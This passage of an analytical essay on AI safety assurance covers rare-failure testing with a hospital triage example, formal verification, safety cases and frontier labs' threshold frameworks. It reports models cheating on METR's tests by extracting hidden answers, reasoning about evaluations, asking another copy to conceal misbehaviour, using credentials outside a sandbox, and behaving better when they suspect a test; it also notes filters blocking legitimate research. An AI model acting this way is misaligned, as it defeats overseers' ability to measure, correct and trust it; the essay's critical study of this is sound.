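A clean run of that length does not make it 95% likely that the assistant is safe, because that probability also depends on how safe such products usually are. If most assistants on the market are unsafe, a larger share of the clean runs will be due to luck.

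Good assistants often fail the test, too. One that misses 0.05% of urgent messages, half the permitted rate, has about a 78% chance of missing at least one of the 3,000. The hospital could allow a single miss and lengthen the test to about 4,700 urgent messages, but it has to decide this in advance. Extending the test whenever a miss turns up would give unsafe assistants extra chances to pass.

The test also depends on the people who check the answers. *Science of Safe AI* lists manual labelling of test data and poor measures of coverage among the weaknesses of testing. If the clinicians overlook one urgent message in 200, and the assistant overlooks the same ones, the test will record no misses even though the true rate is five times the limit.

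### Safe for whom

So far the standard concerns the average patient. Suppose 5% of patients write in a second language and send 5% of the messages, of which the usual 1% are urgent. This group then sends 500 urgent messages a year. An assistant that misses nine patients a year meets the hospital's standard even if all nine are in this group, but the group's miss rate would then be 1.8%.

To get the same assurance for this group as for patients in general, the hospital needs 3,000 urgent messages from the group. Finding that many requires about 300,000 of the group's messages, which arrive over six years as part of 6,000,000 messages overall. If the records show who writes in a second language, the clinicians can skip everyone else's messages, but collecting enough urgent messages from the group still takes six years.

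The test takes twice as long if the hospital divides all its patients into 20 groups of this size and wants to be sure about every one. Each unsafe group has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes grows with the number of unsafe groups. To keep that chance below 5%, the hospital has to cut the chance for each group to 0.25%. Since ln(0.0025) is about −6, each group then needs 6,000 urgent messages, or 12 years of testing.

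Several hospitals could pool their messages, provided the assistant behaves the same way in all of them. Staff could also write artificial messages, provided these resemble what patients send. Both are sensible ways to avoid waiting, but somebody has to defend the assumption behind each.

Choosing the groups is a value judgment, and it determines how much evidence the hospital has to collect. A promise about the average patient takes four months to test, while the same promise about a small minority takes years. The method can't test a promise to each individual patient, because no patient sends 3,000 urgent messages. This limit matters in medicine because, as *Science of Safe AI* points out, each new patient may be unlike anyone in the model's training data.

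### Earlier results on rare failures

Engineers were using this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to language models. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish such a rate for software. By the 3/p rule, the software would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft and 340 years on a thousand.

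Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program so that the versions can outvote a faulty one. This works well if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do, at such low failure rates, takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. They calculated that someone who starts with no strong opinion, and then sees a system run for some number of hours without failing, should give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failing.

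Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the method to driverless cars in 2016. At the time, American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

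People still overestimate what a clean record shows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would still complete such a run 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million at the usual 95% confidence level would take about three million miles without a failure.

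Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that redundancy could give stronger bounds. If two detectors each fail once in 1,000 cases and fail independently, both will fail on the same case only once in 1,000,000. But the warning from 1993 applies here too, because two language models trained on much the same text may both be misled by the same message.

### When the sample misleads

The formula assumes that the messages in the test are a fair sample of the messages to come. This assumption can fail even if nobody does anything wrong, because people adapt to a new system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them, and the million safe miles would then no longer be a good guide to future safety. At the hospital, patients may learn that certain words get a quick reply and start using them for everything.

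Evidence of safety in one setting can also fail to apply in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to its successful use in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

A longer test makes the problem of change worse, because over six years the supplier would probably replace the model several times. Strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero with each new version. By the time the hospital had enough messages from its smallest groups, the result would apply to software it no longer used.

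A random sample of messages shows how often ordinary use triggers a failure, but hostile users search for the rare messages that cause one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They add that someone could plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard for testers to detect.

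A test can use a fair sample and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Kroll and colleagues give the well-known example of a healthcare model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had explicitly worried about bias. More testing against the same cost data would not have revealed the error, because the model was predicting cost as intended.

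The hospital could easily make the same mistake. It might count a message as urgent if the patient got an appointment that day, rather than pay clinicians to read 300,000 messages. Messages from patients who tried to get an appointment and gave up would count as not urgent. The assistant could score perfectly on this test by learning which patients the hospital already neglected.

Like Dobbe, Kroll and colleagues argue that even benchmarks for safety, fairness or alignment test only a component, so they cannot establish that the whole system is safe. In the hospital example, a benchmark that left out the nurses and the queue could not have shown which hospital was safe and which was dangerous.

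### One model and three results

The rule for scoring a test can also matter more than the data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, publishes a 50% time horizon for models. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

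METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
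|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than a year. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend.

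The main problem here is ambiguity. "How long a task can the model do?" may mean within the rules or by any means available. A company that wants working software needs to know what the model can do within the rules. Someone who worries that a model might act against its operators' wishes has reason to count a successful break-in as a skill, though it's a different skill from finishing a month of programming. Vagueness is a problem too, because what a task forbids depends on its wording, and METR thinks the wording also affects how often models cheat.

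METR's report is relevant to the last way a sample can mislead, which is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In the worst form of this, which Dalrymple and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a system recognises features that occur only in tests and acts to subvert the evaluation. In terms of the formula, a clean run counts as evidence of safety because an unsafe assistant would probably have failed. If an unsafe assistant can recognise the test and pass it every time, a clean run of any length provides no such evidence.

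METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI's own incident reports described the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. None of this shows that the model hid anything important from METR. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, since OpenAI would then probably have caught anything worse. But it wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might simply have learned to avoid detection, and tests before release can't rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

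### Proving instead of sampling

A mathematical proof can cover cases that no test has sampled. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which a neural network had learned to add. An automated method worked out the network's algorithm and rewrote it as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for checking programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

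Unlike addition, safety has no exact definition and depends on where a system is used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the best-known attempt to extend proof to safety, divides the task among three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then checks whether the system satisfies the specification, given the world model, and produces a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

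A toy version for the hospital shows how the components work together. The specification is that every message marked "see now" gets an answer the same day. The world model contains two assumptions, that the assistant marks at most 400 messages "see now" on any day and that the clinicians answer up to 400. If no messages are waiting one morning, the clinicians answer all of that day's messages because there are at most 400, so none are waiting the next morning. The same reasoning applies to every later day. This proves that the hospital meets the specification for as long as both assumptions hold, which no amount of testing could show.

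The example also shows why the world model matters. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, verification can cover only how inputs relate to outputs, but people usually care about outcomes. The retuned assistant that marked 820 messages a day "see now" would pass a check on its outputs. With the clinicians' limit in the world model, the proof fails because 420 messages are left over on the first evening.

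Writing the specification raises the problems of definition again. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate. Designers can substitute something measurable, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, whether people get an answer the same day seems a fair measure of whether they are looked after, but a system could satisfy it by sending automatic acknowledgements.

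One of their remedies is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can define a collision with one. Likewise, the hospital can require staff to read every message within four hours, without formally stating which strings of words describe an emergency. If a proof about the staff rota shows that they will, the patients' safety no longer depends much on the assistant's miss rate, and the hospital can do without most of the 300,000 test messages. This seems to me the most useful thing that proof offers a hospital.

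People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring a proof that holds for all of them. The hospital might assume that a nurse spends one to ten minutes on a message. A wider range makes the result more trustworthy but harder to prove, and the proof fails if the set includes a nurse who reads nothing.

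### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection is that such a proof applies to the world model, not to the world itself. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would have reduced the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

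Dickson expects the gap to be widest for the threats that people fear most. Predicting precisely how an unknown virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A commenter on the essay objected that the proponents had asked for something much narrower, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proponents' paper contains both this narrow idea and a more ambitious one. Checking a sequence against a list of known pathogens is feasible but offers no protection against new pathogens. The more ambitious example, an AI system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, is open to Dickson's criticism.

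Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who builds software-testing tools and likes formal methods, makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the three-part scheme has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", since somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He adds that even a small language model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

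Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world may be too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because causing harm can take less knowledge than ruling it out. A burglar needs to understand only one way into a building, while the person who certifies the building as secure has to understand all of them.

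They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down, so regulators and the public can challenge them. In the hospital, a nurse can look at the figure of 400 answers a day and say that it has never been true in January. People can't challenge a test result this way, because the conditions that produced it are mostly unrecorded. The reply is a good defence of writing world models, but a weaker one of the word "guaranteed".

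They also propose to include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a result proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the hospital's assumptions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, perhaps because of a strike or a computer fault. The guarantee then holds for a month with a probability of about 97%, but for a year with a probability of only 69%. These figures support their suggestion that operators deploy a system for a limited period and then verify it again.

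But the hospital needs a basis for its estimate of ε. If it relies on observation, the 3/p rule applies again, and it needs about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without any failure of the assumptions. It may have other grounds for confidence, such as a contract that guarantees staffing. Still, the proof has only moved the need for evidence from the assistant to the hospital around it, roughly as Hatfield-Dodds said.

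As a partial answer, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and handing control to a simpler backup when they appear. If 500 messages marked "see now" arrive by noon, the hospital knows that its proof no longer applies. But it can switch the assistant off only if it has the staff to sort more than 2,700 messages a day by hand.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the limits of verification are fundamental, and not just the result of too little data or computing power. It draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The usual answer to such results is that engineers do not need a method that can verify every possible system, because they can choose to build only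 systems they know how to verify. That answer is reasonable for a firewall but less reassuring for a large language model, because developers train the model before they try to understand how it works.

### Progress since 2025

The idea has gained official support, though its scope has shifted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed "guaranteed safety by design" as a research direction but acknowledged that verifiable world models were still hard to build. The largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple originally directed at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

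ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop developing specialised AI systems to write proofs, because commercial models were improving so quickly that they would soon be able to do this. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. This is a much smaller target than the 2024 paper's examples, which included stabilising the climate, but a proof can cover most of what matters for a firewall.

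There is good evidence that the method works on software of this kind. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann cites an earlier American programme that tested formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by expert testers. The effort of writing proofs has always grown steeply with the size of the system, and she hopes AI will now reduce it. Her longer list of possible applications includes hospital triage.

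In the plan, Ammann also concedes some points to the critics. The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that verifies its outputs, but she reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, people increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She also accepts Dickson's point that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

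World models themselves have advanced less. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a research agenda rather than a finished system. It proposes that AI agents should learn models that people can also analyse formally, and cites work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departed from what it represented. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works, that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to rely on. An error may enter through data, memory or planning, lead to an unsafe decision, and then persist when the model updates itself.

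*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of agents built on large language models (LLMs), found that software that translates ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong. A system can therefore pass verification against a requirement that nobody intended. The hospital might ask for a proof that staff read every urgent message within four hours, and receive a proof only that they read every message *marked* urgent within four hours. The second statement may be true and easy to prove, but it leaves out the patients whose urgent messages the assistant failed to mark.

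The same review finds that monitoring during operation is the most mature technique and the only one with demonstrated use in production, though its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the tasks end safely. A monitor at the hospital could stop the assistant from marking any message that mentions chest pain "can wait", but the patient would be no better off if the blocked message went to a folder that nobody was responsible for opening.

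## How developers and regulators decide that a system is safe enough

Hospitals and AI companies have to decide whether to use a system long before anyone could finish a six-year test, and a proof about a simplified hospital isn't enough to settle the decision. They can organise the decision by writing a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms were writing safety cases decades before AI developers adopted them.

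### A safety case for the hospital's assistant

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough that it could be shown to be false. The hospital might claim that fewer than 10 urgent patients a year will fail to reach a clinician on the day they write, given its present staff and the current version of the assistant. Because the claim is about what happens to patients, it covers the nurses and clinicians as well as the software.

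The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. The assistant marks at least 98% of the 10,000 urgent messages "see now", so it misses at most 200. The nurses read every "can wait" message within four hours and catch at least 96% of the urgent ones, so they miss at most 8. The clinicians give a same-day answer to every urgent message that reaches them. If all of this is true, at most 8 patients a year go without help.

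Each smaller claim needs evidence. Suppose the assistant missed 45 of 3,000 urgent messages in a test, which puts its true miss rate below 2% with 95% confidence. A supervisor also slipped 300 invented urgent messages into the "can wait" pile, and the nurses overlooked 6, which puts their miss rate below 4% with the same confidence. According to last year's records, the clinicians answered up to 400 messages a day. The chance that at least one of the two miss-rate limits is too low may be as high as 10%, so the whole argument has weaker support than either limit does separately.

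The case also assumes that the supplier won't change the model, that the assistant won't mark more than 400 messages "see now" on any day, and that patients will keep writing much as they do now. The hospital should write these assumptions down.

A nurse might object that the supervisor's 300 messages described obvious emergencies, whereas the assistant mostly misses understated ones, which a tired reader would miss too. If the nurses catch only 80% of those, 40 patients a year go without help. The hospital could test the nurses on messages that the assistant missed, but it has only 45 of them. Even if the nurses caught all 45, their true miss rate could be over 6%, or about 13 patients a year. To show that the rate is below 4%, they would have to catch about 75 such messages without a miss, and clinicians would have to read half a year's messages to find that many. Statistics can't settle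 whether the hospital should wait for that evidence, change its claim to the weaker "fewer than 15", or go ahead and record the doubt.

The claim is manageable because it covers only one hospital. Khlaaf proposes that AI developers borrow the operational design domain from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system should behave properly. Assessors judge hazards against this description. General-purpose models have no such description, and she argues that they have so many uses that their safety has become intractable to evaluate. A company that sells one model to hospitals, banks and novelists can't write the safety case on the hospital's behalf.

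### When an argument is too tidy

Nancy Leveson has long objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She would rather engineers looked for ways a system could be unsafe. This problem arose with the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing fourteen people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

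In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, assessors check whether the evidence and logic support the claim. As part of the case, they also look for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim might be false or the argument might fail, and judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The nurse's objection is a defeater, so the hospital would have to answer it, change the claim, or acknowledge it as a residual doubt.

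Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that an organisation could do all this on paper without anyone understanding the result. Developers are under pressure to release quickly, and AI can now write documents that look coherent but reflect no human understanding. The paper uses the term "pathological coherence" for arguments that are coherent only because someone has left out what didn't fit. Assessors should ask whether the case excludes awkward facts, obscures experts' dissent, or works only because its writers narrowed the boundary of the system. The hospital would be doing the last of these if it dealt with the nurse's objection by declaring the "can wait" pile outside the system.

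Their main remedy is a personal statement by whoever makes the decision. The hospital director would have to say which parts of the case she could defend herself, and where she relies on someone else and why. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. She can probably approve the assistant without knowing how a neural network works. But if she doesn't know whether the nurses catch understated emergencies, she must find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or hold off on approval. Proposed exercises include defending the case without automated help and finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument.

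Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The danger was that the agent might secretly work against its users. The exercise raised some good questions, including ones about timing, such as how long it would take to respond to bad behaviour after detecting it, and whether shipped robots might already contain bad code. They report that the method changed the decision, the system and the argument for its safety, but they did not run the tests of understanding they had devised. The trial therefore shows that the method gives a conscientious director more questions to ask, but not that it restrains a director who has already made up her mind. A manager who wants the assistant can file the nurse's objection under "residual doubt" almost as easily as ignore it, so it matters a good deal whether someone with no stake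 in the purchase reads the file.

### The wording of the thresholds

Developers of general-purpose models can't describe every setting where a model will be used, so they usually start from what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. It reaches the Critical level if it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

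Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026. The policy distinguishes models that could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons from models that could help them make novel ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer adds a safety margin for uncertainty and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can propose other criteria.

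| Provision | What someone can count or observe | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Whether a given model is likely to cause them |
| OpenAI: High biological and chemical capability | How much better novices do with the model than with the tools of 2021 | How much help is "meaningful" |
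| OpenAI: Critical cyber capability | Whether an attack works, and whether a human stepped in | What counts as "many", "hardened", "critical" or "novel" |
| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | Whether progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | What counts as a "generational" improvement |
| OpenAI: safeguards | How often the model refuses harmful requests | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
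| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | How people perform in trials with the model | What help is "significant", and which weapons are "novel" |
| EU code: risk acceptance | Whether the model has reached a tier | Where to put the tiers, how wide to make the margin, and what is acceptable |

Every provision contains something measurable, but each still requires a person to use judgement to reach a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, which calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and names the people who exercise it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Naming who decides is a sensible way to handle borderline cases, though everyone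 named here belongs to OpenAI.

The framework also handles negative results awkwardly. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to draw out more ability. Yet if scores on automated tests stay below preset levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold and recommend no further action, which treats the lower bound as an upper bound. The group can order a deeper investigation instead, but the framework mostly leaves that to its discretion.

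*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High standard for safeguards "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Whether a model is safe enough to release may also depend on what competitors do, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise.

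European law leaves most of this discretion in place, because the EU code holds developers to tiers they write themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and a Californian law, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The code does constrain developers somewhat by requiring at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. If a model reaches its developer's top tier, which for OpenAI is Critical, the developer has to define a higher one, or justify some other criterion, before it can claim under the code that the risk is acceptable.

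### How OpenAI decided about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its upcoming model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

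With only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. By acting on "cannot rule out", OpenAI put that burden on anyone who thought Astra was less capable.

On 1 September OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened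 browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it doesn't clearly satisfy the wording. The first condition requires success in "many" critical systems, and the published examples concern a browser, an operating system and the software in the benchmark. Astra would meet the condition on a loose reading of "many" but might not on a strict one, which is how supervaluationists describe a borderline case. OpenAI resolved the doubt cautiously, which was more sensible than waiting until Astra had broken into more systems.

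Deciding that the safeguards were good enough was harder, because a generous reading of the evidence for them favours release. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed, because other protections back up the refusals. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests were run, since even zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It published no figure for the remaining risk or for the level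 it would have considered too high.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that stronger safeguards may also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Like the hospital, OpenAI has to trade off misses against false alarms, but it has a less exact idea of how much harm a miss would cause.

In the framework, OpenAI had also promised to halt further development at the Critical cyber level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused, for two weeks, one kind of training on models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.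 According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the duty began. If it began when Astra acquired the capability, the training that continued in August probably broke the promise, unless OpenAI had already specified the required safeguards. If it began only when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level, the new controls were in place by then and there was nothing left to halt. The second reading is convenient for OpenAI, which also controls the date of the declaration. OpenAI did accept real delays, though, and its monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

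OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, as a safety case should, though the company still judges whether they have met it.

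### How Anthropic decides that a threshold is still ahead

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) found that the model had reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

Deciding that a model has reached a threshold takes different evidence from deciding that it has not. A developer can treat a threshold as reached on suspicion alone, but if the suspicion is wrong, legitimate users are restricted unnecessarily. These restrictions matter, since the safeguards on Anthropic's broadly available Fable models block most biology research tasks. A finding that a model has *not* reached a threshold has to rest on what people failed to do with it. Nobody can responsibly test whether a team of experts would succeed in building a new pathogen, so evaluators use substitute tasks and judge how far the results apply to the real one.

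Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons to revise thresholds as knowledge improves, but anyone comparing verdicts from different months has to check whether the model, the evidence or the threshold has changed.

Showing that a model is below a capability threshold gets harder as models improve. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, examines a threshold for autonomous work. In one experiment the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic's tests were close to useless for ruling out the threshold, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and on qualitative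 impressions. It acknowledged being in a "gray zone". The staff knew the model well, but they also had strong reason to hope it was below the threshold.

Anthropic also relies on its assessments of earlier models when it assesses a new one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk, meaning the risk of harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low". This approach saves work and is reasonable within limits, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* finds a related weakness in another card, where reassuring conclusions depended on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt. The critique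 praises the card's honesty and doesn't claim that the model was unsafe.

The August report has the structure of a safety case. One of its claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, each with a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question, each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, the arguments can support the stronger claim if they are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, four independent ones would cut them to an eighty-first. But if a model could recognise tests and behave well in them, several of the arguments might fail together, and all four could cut the odds to little less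 than a third. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful for catching errors but is hardly independent.

To its credit, Anthropic sometimes revises its verdicts for the worse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the August report disclosed the gap named in the title and downgraded a verdict from February. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed a changed assessment to increased uncertainty after several AI models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations. So a verdict can change because the developer realizes it knew less than it thought, even if the model has stayed the same. But no published number separates "very low" from "low", so readers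 can see the direction of such a change but not its size.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a decision affected by the same difficulty. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for its new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design had tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic had also put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the new models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because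 the models thought they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this suspicion makes their real-world conduct harder to predict.

### Exact rules, vague standards and who interprets them

Lawyers distinguish exact rules, such as a speed limit, from vaguer standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument that law can't avoid vagueness altogether, because no legislature can foresee every case. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but the lawmakers may never have thought about roller skates. Jeremy Waldron adds that a vague standard can still guide people, because a driver who has to go at a reasonable speed must consider conditions such as fog.

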